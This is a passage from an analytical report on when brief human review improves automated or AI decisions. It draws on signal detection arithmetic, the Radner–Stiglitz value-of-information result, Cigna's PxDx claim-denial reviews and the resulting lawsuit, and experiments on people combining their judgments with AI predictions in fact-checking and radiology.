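In a quick review the roles are different, because the alternative to a review is the AI alone. The formula still applies, because λ·τ_A is the strength of the shared cues, which is the same whichever party we call the adviser. But the useful measure of overlap is now s, the share of the *reviewer's* cues that the system has already used. If a system uses 100 cues and the reviewer looks at only five of them, λ is 0.05, which suggests little overlap, but s is 1, so the reviewer has nothing to add.

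Exchanging the roles in Amin and colleagues' result gives a condition for reviews by someone who neglects the overlap. If s is below 0.5, the review reduces the expected error however weak the reviewer's evidence is, leaving aside the cost of time. If s is above 0.5, it does so only when:

τ_H > (τ_0 + τ_A)·(2s − 1)

Suppose τ_0 is 1 and τ_A is 9. If the system has already used 60% of the reviewer's cues, τ_H has to exceed 2, so the reviewer's evidence must be more than about a fifth as strong as the system's. If the system has used 80%, τ_H has to exceed 6, so the reviewer's evidence must be more than two thirds as strong. A reviewer is unlikely to get evidence that strong from a few seconds with the file.

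The exchange also changes what happens as systems improve. Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant within a field, because a better AI picks up new and already known cues in steady proportions. But the reviewer's side of the overlap, s, doesn't stay constant. Each cue the system gains from the records may be one less that the reviewer can contribute, until only cues the system can't reach are left.

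The model is theoretical and deals with numerical estimates, not flags. It also assumes that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. But a reviewer who sees the output first may stop looking once it seems plausible, and so gather fewer cues than the model assumes.

There is good evidence that professionals make the mistake described in the model. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. Measured against the combined opinion of five specialists, its predictions were more accurate than the assessments of 78% of the radiologists.

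Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists the AI's predictions moved their answers towards the AI's but did not improve the quality of those answers on average, whereas showing them the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its reading of the X-ray as independent of their own. The paper shows that the predictions would still have helped if radiologists had only given the AI too little weight, so the harm came from treating the two readings as independent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

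### Measuring what each side adds

An organisation that has recorded outputs, reviewers' decisions and the right answers can estimate marginal value directly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for measuring what reviewers add to a system, or what a system adds to reviewers. To measure what reviewers add, an analyst trains one statistical model to predict the right answer from the outputs alone, and another to predict it from the outputs and the reviewers' decisions together. For each case, the analyst picks the action that looks best under each prediction. The average difference in payoff between the two sets of actions is the value of what the reviewers know that the outputs don't reflect. If L and M are the payoffs, this value is in the same units as our earlier net values.

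The method assumes that any information people use shows up in their decisions. It also requires well-calibrated predictions, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. On a scale from 0% (no information) to 100% (everything recorded about the videos and the answers), the AI's predictions were worth about 65%, people's first answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%.

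So people who saw the prediction gave answers worth less than half as much as the prediction. Keeping the AI's output would have been better than replacing it with their revised answers. The participants weren't experts, and trained reviewers might do better. But participants used visible clues, such as a flickering face, hardly any better in their revised answers, and Guo and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the AI without working through the evidence.

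Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports with five AI models that predicted heart problems from chest X-rays, using blood tests as the standard. Combining the reports with any one of the models gave more information than either did alone.

New information helps only if the recipient can see where it lies. In a third study, 421 people estimated house prices with help from one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the participants couldn't interpret, so it offered them more new information. Overall, people's errors fell by about 6 percentage points with either AI. The more informative AI helped significantly more only when the screen highlighted where the AI's information went beyond the participants' own. Errors then fell by 6.9 points, compared with 5.3 for the other AI.

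### Where new evidence comes from

The emergency doctors could ask their patients about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The risk score leaves them out, and a patient's electronic record may not list them either. The radiologists' new evidence was in the patient's written history. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A history of persistent cough points to pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely.

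All of this takes longer than a quick review allows. Opening a second document and finding the relevant line can use up the few seconds available, and a phone call takes minutes. In a few seconds, a clerk can read what is already on the screen, which is often little more than what the system used.

Local knowledge is the main exception, because the reviewer already has it. A caseworker who knows that a factory closed last month can almost immediately flag a benefit decision based on wages from that factory. Such knowledge covers only some cases, and the organisation loses it if it moves the reviews to another city.

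An organisation can also show the reviewer evidence the system doesn't use, such as a line from the doctor's letter beside the output of a system that reads only billing codes. But once the letter is available electronically, engineers can often feed it to the system too. If they do, the reviewer loses that advantage.

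## How long must a review last before it adds anything?

A reviewer who looks longer usually notices more, but not every second improves the decisions. When a system is usually right, the reviewer can learn something in the first seconds without changing any decision.

Suppose a reviewer sorts outputs into "looks right" and "looks wrong". Without looking, the reviewer can only toss a coin, so h and f are both 50%. Each second of looking adds one percentage point to h and subtracts one from f. The system is wrong 5% of the time, each case has two possible answers, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

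Before the review, the odds that an output is wrong are 1 to 19. After 10 seconds of review, h is 60% and f is 40%, so a flag multiplies those odds by 1.5, and a flagged output has about a 7% chance of being wrong. After 40 seconds, that chance is 32%. In both cases, the best decision is to let the output stand, as it would be without a review. A flag becomes strong enough to act on only at 45 seconds, when h reaches 95% and f falls to 5%. Until then, the review's value of information is zero. After that, each extra second adds 10 right decisions per 1,000.

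The reviewer improves at a steady rate, but a belief that starts at 5% takes a long time to pass 50%.

### The Radner–Stiglitz result

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. They measured the amount of information by a number, θ, that starts at zero. It could be the hours a firm spends on market research, an example given by Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Let V(θ) be the expected value of the best decisions someone can make with that much information. The theorem assumes a finite number of possible states of the world, a finite number of possible signals, and two further conditions:

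- As θ rises from zero, the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly. (In mathematical terms, it is differentiable at zero.)
- The best response to each signal changes gradually as θ rises from zero, and at zero it is the same action for every signal.

Under these conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero (V′(0) = 0), provided that the slope exists.

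Chade and Schlee sketch the reason. A little information could change what the decision-maker does after a signal, but their original action was already the best one for their starting belief, so a tiny adjustment gains almost nothing. The information also changes how often each signal appears, but this makes no difference while the same action follows every signal.

If the information is to be useful at all, its value must therefore rise faster later than at the start. Economists call this a *nonconcavity*. It is unusual, because the first unit of something is usually worth the most. As a result, nobody who pays by the unit will buy a small quantity of information, and as the price falls, demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount.

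The result does not apply to someone who starts out indifferent between two actions. If a system is wrong half the time and the stakes are equal, reversing every output is as good as letting every output stand, so even weak evidence can decide between them. In the coin-toss example, the first second of review would then add 10 right decisions per 1,000. With two possible answers, the reviewer is indifferent when e·L = (1 − e)·M. For a system that is wrong 5% of the time, this happens when correcting an error does 19 times as much good as overturning a right output does harm. How soon a review becomes useful therefore depends on the stakes as well as the error rate.

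A clue that settles the matter by itself is another exception. Chade and Schlee give an example with two equally likely states and a signal that can appear in only one of them. The signal appears with probability θ, so it is rare when θ is small, but anyone who sees it knows the state for certain. Because it changes belief so sharply, even a small amount of such information can have value. A bill with another patient's name on it is close to this kind of clue.

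De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A Tight Sufficient Condition for Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, looked for a condition that concerns only the evidence, and defined a measure of how fast the signals begin to differ from no information. If that initial speed is zero, the first bit of information has zero marginal value whatever the decision-maker's payoffs. If it is positive, then under general assumptions someone with the right payoffs would gain immediately. For example, a reviewer learns nothing in the first three seconds if they are spent waiting for a file to load, so those seconds add no value even for an organisation that is completely undecided.

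Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that whether information starts out worthless depends on how we measure its quantity, a point Radner and Stiglitz had also made. Whitmeyer measures it by how far, on average, the information moves the decision-maker's beliefs. One such measure is the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many different signals then contain the same amount of information. The marginal value at zero is positive if the decision-maker gets the most useful of these signals, and almost always zero if the decision-maker gets the least useful.

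A small amount of information about 1,000 claims could be a slight hint about every claim, which may change no decisions, or near-proof about a handful, which can change several. An organisation that pays its reviewers by the hour naturally measures review in seconds. Whether a second of review gives hints or near-proof depends on the files and the screen, so it can't be determined from theory alone.

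Stretches in which extra review time adds little can also recur later. According to *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions*, the value of continued processing can start to rise more steeply each time the evidence becomes strong enough to change an action. A reviewer who can escalate as well as override may therefore gain in steps, first when a flag justifies a fuller examination and again when it justifies an override.

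### A worked example in seconds

To put numbers on the early part of the curve, we have to assume how fast a reviewer's sensitivity grows. Suppose that

d' = 0.5 × √(seconds)

The value of d' grows with the square root of review time if every second adds an independent impression of the same quality. Four times as many impressions quadruple the accumulated difference between right and wrong outputs but only double the random noise, so d' doubles. The factor of 0.5 is invented. With it, the clerk from the first section, whose d' was 1.13, would spend about five seconds on each output.

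In the calculation below for a 16-second review, we again assume that the system is wrong 5% of the time, that there are only two possible answers, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. We also assume that the reviewer uses the best possible cutoff, which few real reviewers will.

1. Sensitivity is 0.5 × √16, so d' = 2.
2. The best cutoff is again where an impression is 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If right outputs peak at 0 on the line of impressions and wrong ones at 2, that point is at ln(19)/d' + d'/2, which is 1.47 + 1, or 2.47.
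3. Of the right outputs, 0.67% look worse than that, so f = 0.0067. The cutoff is 0.47 above the peak for wrong outputs, and 31.8% of them lie beyond it, so h = 0.318.
4. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 50 × 0.318 = 15.9 wrong outputs and breaks 950 × 0.0067 = 6.4 right ones. The net gain is 9.5.

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Seconds per case | d' | Wrong outputs fixed (of 50) | Right outputs broken (of 950) | Net gain per 1,000 |
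|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 2 | 15.9 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| 36 | 3 | 34.9 | 6.2 | 28.7 |
| 64 | 4 | 44.8 | 3.0 | 41.9 |

Quadrupling the review time from 4 to 16 seconds increases the gain about 100 times. A four-second reviewer with a d' of 1 has some ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, but the evidence is so weak that the reviewer does best by objecting to only about one output in 1,600. Even then, the objection is right only 57% of the time.

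The original theorem doesn't cover this example, because impressions here vary continuously and d' rises very steeply at first. The start of the review still adds almost nothing, because a reviewer with little evidence almost never has an impression strong enough to overcome odds of 19 to 1. If the system were wrong half the time, the same four seconds would add about 190 right decisions per 1,000.

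### Four seconds for everyone or 36 for a few

Suppose the organisation has 4,000 seconds of review time a day for 1,000 cases. If it spends four seconds on every case, it gains about 0.09 correct decisions a day, or one every 11 days. If it instead picks 111 cases at random, spends 36 seconds on each and leaves the other 889 unreviewed, it gains about 3 a day. That is about 35 times as much, and choosing cases that are more likely to be wrong would gain even more.

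Under this assumed curve, the best review length for a random sample of cases is about 33 seconds, and anything from 30 to 36 seconds does almost as well. Each 1,000 seconds of review time then adds about 0.8 correct decisions, starting with the first case reviewed. Concentrating the time on a few cases removes the flat start, because it gives strong evidence about those cases instead of weak evidence about all of them. Whitmeyer draws the same distinction between useful and useless ways of delivering a given amount of information.

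A manager may still want someone to check every output, perhaps because each customer is supposed to get a review. The reviewer's cutoff then matters a great deal. The four-second reviewer in the table objects to almost nothing. If that reviewer instead had a neutral criterion, with the cutoff midway between the two peaks, h would be 0.69 and f would be 0.31. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer would fix about 35 wrong outputs and break about 293 right ones, lowering accuracy from 95% to 69%.

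The neutral reviewer also improves with more time, but slowly. At 36 seconds they still break about 17 more outputs than they fix, and they need about 43 seconds per case to match the system alone. At 43 seconds, a reviewer with the best cutoff would add about 33 right decisions per 1,000. The minimum length of a useful review therefore depends partly on how readily the reviewer objects. If the reviewer can't be persuaded to let doubtful-looking outputs stand, a short review is worse than no review.

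Wages set a minimum even for the reviewer with the best cutoff. At $25 an hour, a second costs about 0.7 cents. The *minimum useful review time* is the shortest review whose gain covers its own cost:

- If each mistake costs $100, it is a little over 5 seconds.
- If each mistake costs $20, it is about 10 seconds.
- If each mistake costs less than about $8.70, no length of review pays for itself.

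As the cost of a mistake rises past $8.70, the best review length jumps from zero to about 33 seconds. This is the jump in demand we would expect from Radner and Stiglitz's result. When the stakes are high, the best length is well above the minimum. If each mistake costs $100, the review should last more than a minute and a half, as long as the file still contains something new to the reviewer.

### What would change the curve

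The assumed curve starts the moment the reviewer begins, but the reviewer first has to open the case, find the relevant field and work out what the system decided. If this takes 10 seconds, a 16-second review leaves 6 seconds for judging, and the gain drops from 9.5 to about 0.6 per 1,000. The best length for a random sample rises from 33 seconds to about 50. A better screen could therefore help more than extra staff, because every second it saves goes to the part of the review where the gain rises fastest.

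A very short review of every case can be better than a longer review of fewer cases if some errors are visible at a glance. Suppose that 10 of the 50 wrong outputs have an unmistakable sign, such as another patient's name, that the reviewer spots within four seconds and that never appears on a right output. Spending four seconds on every case would then gain 10 right decisions instead of 0.09, provided that the reviewer objects only to outputs with such a sign. Spending 36 seconds on each of 111 random cases would gain only about 3.5, even if the reviewer judged the remaining evidence as well as before.

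This may be fairly common. The language model described earlier, which checked drafts against financial statements, caught 32% of the planted defects with a single lookup. Its catch rate rose from the first lookup, presumably because one line in a statement can be enough to expose a wrong figure. An organisation that knows which errors a quick check can expose could give its reviewers a short list of things to look for, though software could probably check many of them more cheaply.

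The square-root rule holds only if the reviewer takes in new evidence every second. If the reviewer has taken in everything on the screen after 16 seconds, d' stays at 2 and the gain stays at 9.5 per 1,000, however long the review lasts. If the screen holds only four seconds' worth of evidence, the gain can't exceed 0.09 per 1,000. A reviewer who sees only what the system has already used may run out of new evidence almost immediately.

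The curve can also rise more slowly than the formula implies when a reviewer's impressions aren't independent of each other. Someone who decides in the first second that a claim looks fine may spend the next ten confirming it. An organisation would have to measure h and f at several review lengths to know its own curve.

### The 1.2 seconds at Cigna

ProPublica's March 2023 report on Cigna describes a real case at the far left of the curve. The company's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken doctors about 100 hours. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

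Cigna disputes this picture. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the process started only after treatment, so no patient went without care because of it, and that most people whose claims it denied paid nothing extra. On a web page about the process, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. The 94% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 6% Cigna was right to deny.

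In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. They said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. They also argued that the directors could work efficiently because they relied on policies Cigna had already developed from the medical literature.

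If the average is accurate and covers all the time the doctors spent, at most 4% of the claims can have taken 30 seconds or longer, because 4% of claims at 30 seconds each would account for the entire average. The doctors therefore cannot have studied the patient's record in more than a small fraction of cases.

The 1.2-second average could include some much longer reviews. If doctors signed 98% of the denials in 0.2 seconds each and spent 50 seconds on each of the other 2%, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. This could even be a sensible use of time if the doctors picked the right 2%. The former employees' accounts of signing in batches without opening files count against this reading, but they are separate evidence from the time figure.

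The figure also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. If doctors wrote the matching rule carefully, it might have been right nearly every time, and a longer review would have found few errors. The rule might also have been badly wrong for some groups of patients. Appeals wouldn't settle this, because people may pay a wrongly denied bill to avoid the trouble of appealing. ProPublica found a company document in which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

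To catch some errors, Cigna's doctors would have needed the patient's medical record as well as more time. By the company's own description, they had much the same codes and policies that the software had already compared. Another 30 seconds with those might have revealed an occasional mistake in the software's comparison, but not a fact missing from the claim. The outside reviewer who found Nick van Terheyden's blood test justified had read his medical record.

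The formula above can't convert 1.2 seconds into a catch rate, because its factor of 0.5 is invented and its 5% error rate isn't based on Cigna. But the general argument still applies. If PxDx denials were usually right and the few wrong ones had no obvious sign, a one-second review would have been very unlikely to improve any decision.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had promised decisions by doctors and used software instead. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let other claims proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Cigna had argued that its process met the plan's requirement for a decision by a medical director. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Drozd disagreed, finding that the plan's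 wording did not permit a process in which an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the allegations were enough for the case to continue, so he did not establish how long the doctors took or what they read.

Drozd also removed three of the six original plaintiffs after Cigna submitted a statement that PxDx had not denied their claims. By August 2026 two plaintiffs were left, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court's schedule sets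 the trial for 30 November 2027.

Even a ruling against Cigna might not settle whether longer reviews would have produced better decisions. If the plan promised members a doctor's judgment, Cigna could have broken that promise even if every denial was medically correct. To measure what the reviews added, someone would have to take a sample of the denied claims, examine each patient's record in full, and compare the findings with what the doctors did in the time they had.

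## Do people improve on accurate systems in controlled experiments?

In a controlled experiment, researchers can choose cases with known answers. They can then count how many of a system's mistakes people correct and how many of its right answers people overturn.

The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this in an experiment with an AI whose confidence ranged from near certainty to a coin toss (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised August 2026). Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.

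### Checking facts with an AI's help

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements, drawn at random from a database of about 42,000 that annotators had written from Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. For each one, participants saw an AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They set a slider to their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They then saw the right answer. Each correct classification earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities gave a better chance of winning another $20.

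The AI was GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, without internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities before showing them to anyone.

The main result is a curve, V(x), which gives the share of statements that people classified correctly when the AI's probability that a statement was true was x. Someone who followed the AI would answer "true" whenever x was above one half, and would be right with probability x. Below one half they would answer "false" and be right with probability 1 − x. At x = 0.8, for example, people improve on the AI only if V(0.8) is higher than 0.8.

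| AI's probability of "true" | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people shown the probability, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People beat the AI only when its probability lay between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range they would have done better to copy it. Their gains on the uncertain cases and losses on the confident ones roughly cancelled out, so over all statements they were right 73.5% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

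We can read a measured break-even error rate from the ends of the range. At 0.33 the AI's best answer is "false", which is wrong 33% of the time, and at 0.69 it is "true", which is wrong 31% of the time. So these participants improved on the AI only where it was wrong about a third of the time or more. Corrections and wrongful overrides balance at that error rate, so people were only about twice as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one.

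That result is weak, given that participants had far more time than a quick review allows. They spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and said they had consulted an outside source for 64% of the statements.

### Five ways to divide the work

The curve can also predict how other arrangements would perform, if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, if participants knew only that 65% of all statements were true, their accuracy should be about V(0.65), or 67%.

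Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to choose five arrangements. In August 2024, they registered a plan to test them, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. In September, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each arrangement.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
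| People decide every case and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three broad levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, because more than half of the statements no longer went to a person.

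The best arrangement still beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, or 16 more right answers per 1,000 statements. All of that gain came from the statements that people judged, a little under half of the total, so people added roughly 35 right answers for every 1,000 statements they judged. When people had to judge every statement, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points.

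Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, a gain small enough to be chance. A probability close to 50% gives little information, and people did about as well on these statements by themselves.

The researchers also trained a statistical model to combine the AI's probabilities with the participants' own stated probabilities in the best possible way, and it reached 75.3%. The participants' knowledge therefore added about two points to what the AI achieved alone, and simply sending them the uncertain cases captured most of that gain.

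The predictions were furthest off for people working without the AI's probability, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. If so, accuracy depends on more than the probability people see, though the effect here was small.

### Why people overruled a confident AI

People who overrule an AI too often may be giving too little weight to its answer or too much to their own impressions. Both errors produce the same bad overrides, so the curve V(x) does not show which is the cause.

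The participants' stated probabilities suggest overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. The mismatch was worst among people who said they had not used an outside source.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers estimated how much people knew by themselves from the participants who had worked without the AI's probability. They then estimated how people combined that knowledge with the AI's answer. In a simple version of the model, someone who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly gives each a weight of 1. Participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8, a little too low, and their own a weight of 1.6, much too high.

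Suppose a reviewer with these weights checks an output that is 95% likely to be right, which is odds of 19 to 1. At equal stakes, the reviewer should override it only if their own evidence against it is stronger than 19 to 1. But the weights act as powers on the odds, and the reviewer gives their own evidence twice the weight of the output, so they override once that evidence exceeds the square root of 19, or about 4.4 to 1. At that point the output is still 81% likely to be right. In signal detection terms, overconfidence has set the reviewer's cutoff for overriding too low, though their sensitivity may be as good as anyone's.

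Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for perfect reasoning. Correcting how much weight people gave the AI's answer would have added only 0.1 points. This analysis is less reliable than the comparison of the five arrangements, because they did not register it in advance and it depends on assumptions about what people knew on their own.

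Participants also tried less hard when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when its probability was 100% than when it was 50%. This did reduce the quality of their own information, but only slightly, and mostly on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Spending less time on those cases was partly sensible, since there were fewer errors to find. The damage came from people who overruled the AI anyway, on evidence that did not justify it. (The danger that reviewers stop looking properly is the subject of a later section.)

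### How similar is taking advice to reviewing a decision?

The participants made their own decisions with the AI's output in view, so they were not strictly reviewers. The effect is still measured as it would be for a review, by comparing the final decisions with those the AI would have made alone. However, some features of the experiment would be unusual at work.

Participants had to set the slider for every statement, so disagreeing with the AI took no more effort than agreeing. When people review finished decisions, doing nothing lets the output stand, and objecting may require extra clicks and a written reason. We expect this difference to reduce both good and bad overrides. Such reviewers may therefore lower accuracy less than these participants did when the system is confident, and raise it less when the system is uncertain.

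Participants also saw the AI's confidence level. A claims reviewer may see only the word "deny", whether the system's confidence was 51% or 99%. In the experiment, almost all the benefit of involving people came from directing them to the uncertain cases. A reviewer who can't see the confidence level has to work out which decisions to question without that help.

The error rates also differ. GPT-4o was wrong about 27% of the time, and few organisations would let a system with that error rate control payments. The experiment most resembled a mature automated system in the cases where the AI was confident, and people made the results worse in those cases.

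### The same people with a stronger AI

Because V(x) describes the people and not the AI, the researchers could also estimate what would happen if a better model replaced GPT-4o. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, rate 5,000 of the statements, then used the original curve to project how people would respond to its probabilities.

| AI | AI alone | People decide every case (projected) | Only uncertain cases go to people (projected) | Share of cases sent to people |
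|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

In this projection, people who decide every case add 0.8 points to GPT-4o and take 3.4 points away from Sol with web search, although their skill is the same in both rows. We derived the same pattern earlier for a single reviewer behind systems of different quality, but there we used invented rates, and here we use measured behaviour.

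Sol would still send about one statement in seven to people, but human review would add less than half a point overall. Most of those statements are near the edges of the uncertain range, where people are barely better than the AI.

No participant saw Sol's ratings, so the projection assumes that people would respond to a 90% from Sol as they did to a 90% from GPT-4o. It also assumes that they would judge the statements Sol is unsure about as accurately as they judged the ones GPT-4o was unsure about. This second assumption seems optimistic for the version with web search. Participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they had evidence it lacked. Sol can run the same searches, so people may also struggle with the statements it is still unsure about.

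Faulty answers in the database add further uncertainty. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer. The official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, and Sol was wrong in the other eight. If that proportion held for all the disagreements, Sol's true error rate would be about 5%, not 13.6%, but a sample of 20 is far too small to establish that. When people seemed to correct Sol, they might sometimes have been agreeing with a faulty official answer.

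The participants were also members of the public with no training in checking facts. Professionals might have a better curve.

### Radiologists gave the AI too little weight

In the radiology experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' assessments on average. The August 2026 version of the paper keeps this conclusion from 2023 and explains the result more fully.

Seeing the AI's predictions closed about 18% of the gap between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's. The radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient on average, and slightly longer with the AI than without it. To compare the same radiologist on the same X-ray, Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read each case in separate sessions at least two weeks apart, so they would not remember the AI's earlier prediction.

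Where the AI's confident predictions helped radiologists, the AI alone still did better than radiologists who had seen them. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction. In the fact-checking experiment, an uncertain probability neither helped nor hurt.

The radiologists also made different errors of judgment from the fact-checkers. In the model that best fitted the data, they gave their own reading a weight of 0.88, close to the correct value of 1, but gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26. When the AI's evidence should have led them to multiply the odds of disease by 10, they multiplied the odds by about 1.8. This underweighting was in addition to the correlation neglect described earlier.

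*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* suggests that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is a guess based on two experiments that differed in many other ways. If it is right, amateurs would need to learn how often their own hunches are wrong, and professionals how often the system is right. Until they do, both groups override the system too readily, because a yes-or-no decision with equal stakes on either side depends only on how much weight reviewers give their own judgment relative to the system's advice.

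The radiology paper estimates that 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI than without it. Neither experience nor unaided skill reliably predicted who would benefit, but the paper cites work by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI.

The radiologists also had information the AI lacked. On a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85 and an ideal combination of the AI with a radiologist's unaided reading scored 0.88. For cloudy areas in the lung, one of the study's two main conditions, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis does enough harm.

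In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring proposed changing the AI as well as the people, by training it to focus on information that people are not already using. Such an AI might be less accurate by itself but more useful to a person, and people would no longer be wrong to treat its evidence as independent of their own.

### Intervening more than ability warrants

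Douer and Meyer tested how far people adjust to the quality of a classifier in the factory experiment whose payoffs we used earlier. They calculated how much influence each inspector should have on the final decisions, given the abilities of the inspector and the classifier, and compared this with the influence the inspectors actually had. In general the two were closely related, so people did rely more on the classifier when they should. But inspectors with poor ability who worked with a much better classifier relied on it less than they should have and intervened too often.

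A calculation shows that such an inspector should rarely override an accurate classifier. Suppose that half of all items are defective, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the inspector has a d' of 1 and forms impressions independently of the classifier. If the classifier's d' is also 1, it is wrong 31% of the time. The inspector should then override about 18% of its outputs, which would add 51 correct decisions per 1,000. If the classifier's d' is 2.3, it is wrong 12.5% of the time, and the inspector should override fewer than 2% of its outputs. Even ideal overrides would add only three correct decisions per 1,000.

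If the inspector moves from the weaker classifier to the better one and keeps the old cutoff, they correct about 47 wrong outputs per 1,000 but make about 84 right ones wrong. Accuracy falls from 87.5% to about 84%. Even a careful inspector can cause this drop by trusting their own eyes as much as they did with the weaker classifier.

### The older experiments and the case for feedback

These results fit a broader set of older experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It compared results across different tasks using *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

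On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

The figure of −0.54 measures the combination against the AI alone, which is the relevant comparison for a review. The figure of 0.46 measures it against people alone. People outperformed the AI in those experiments, so the combination's gain over the AI must have been larger than 0.46.

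Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Human judgment helped with the bird pictures. The AI alone made 270 errors per 1,000 pictures, and people with its help made 100, so they must have corrected at least 170 of its errors (63%), and more if they overturned any right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. The hotel reviews were harder for people than for the AI, and their 55% accuracy was close to guessing, so they had little basis for choosing which of its answers to reject.

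Newer systems have surpassed the ones used in these experiments, so people may no longer outperform AI on a task where they did in 2021. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the analysis provides little evidence about arrangements in which the AI handles some cases alone. Results also varied widely, even after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

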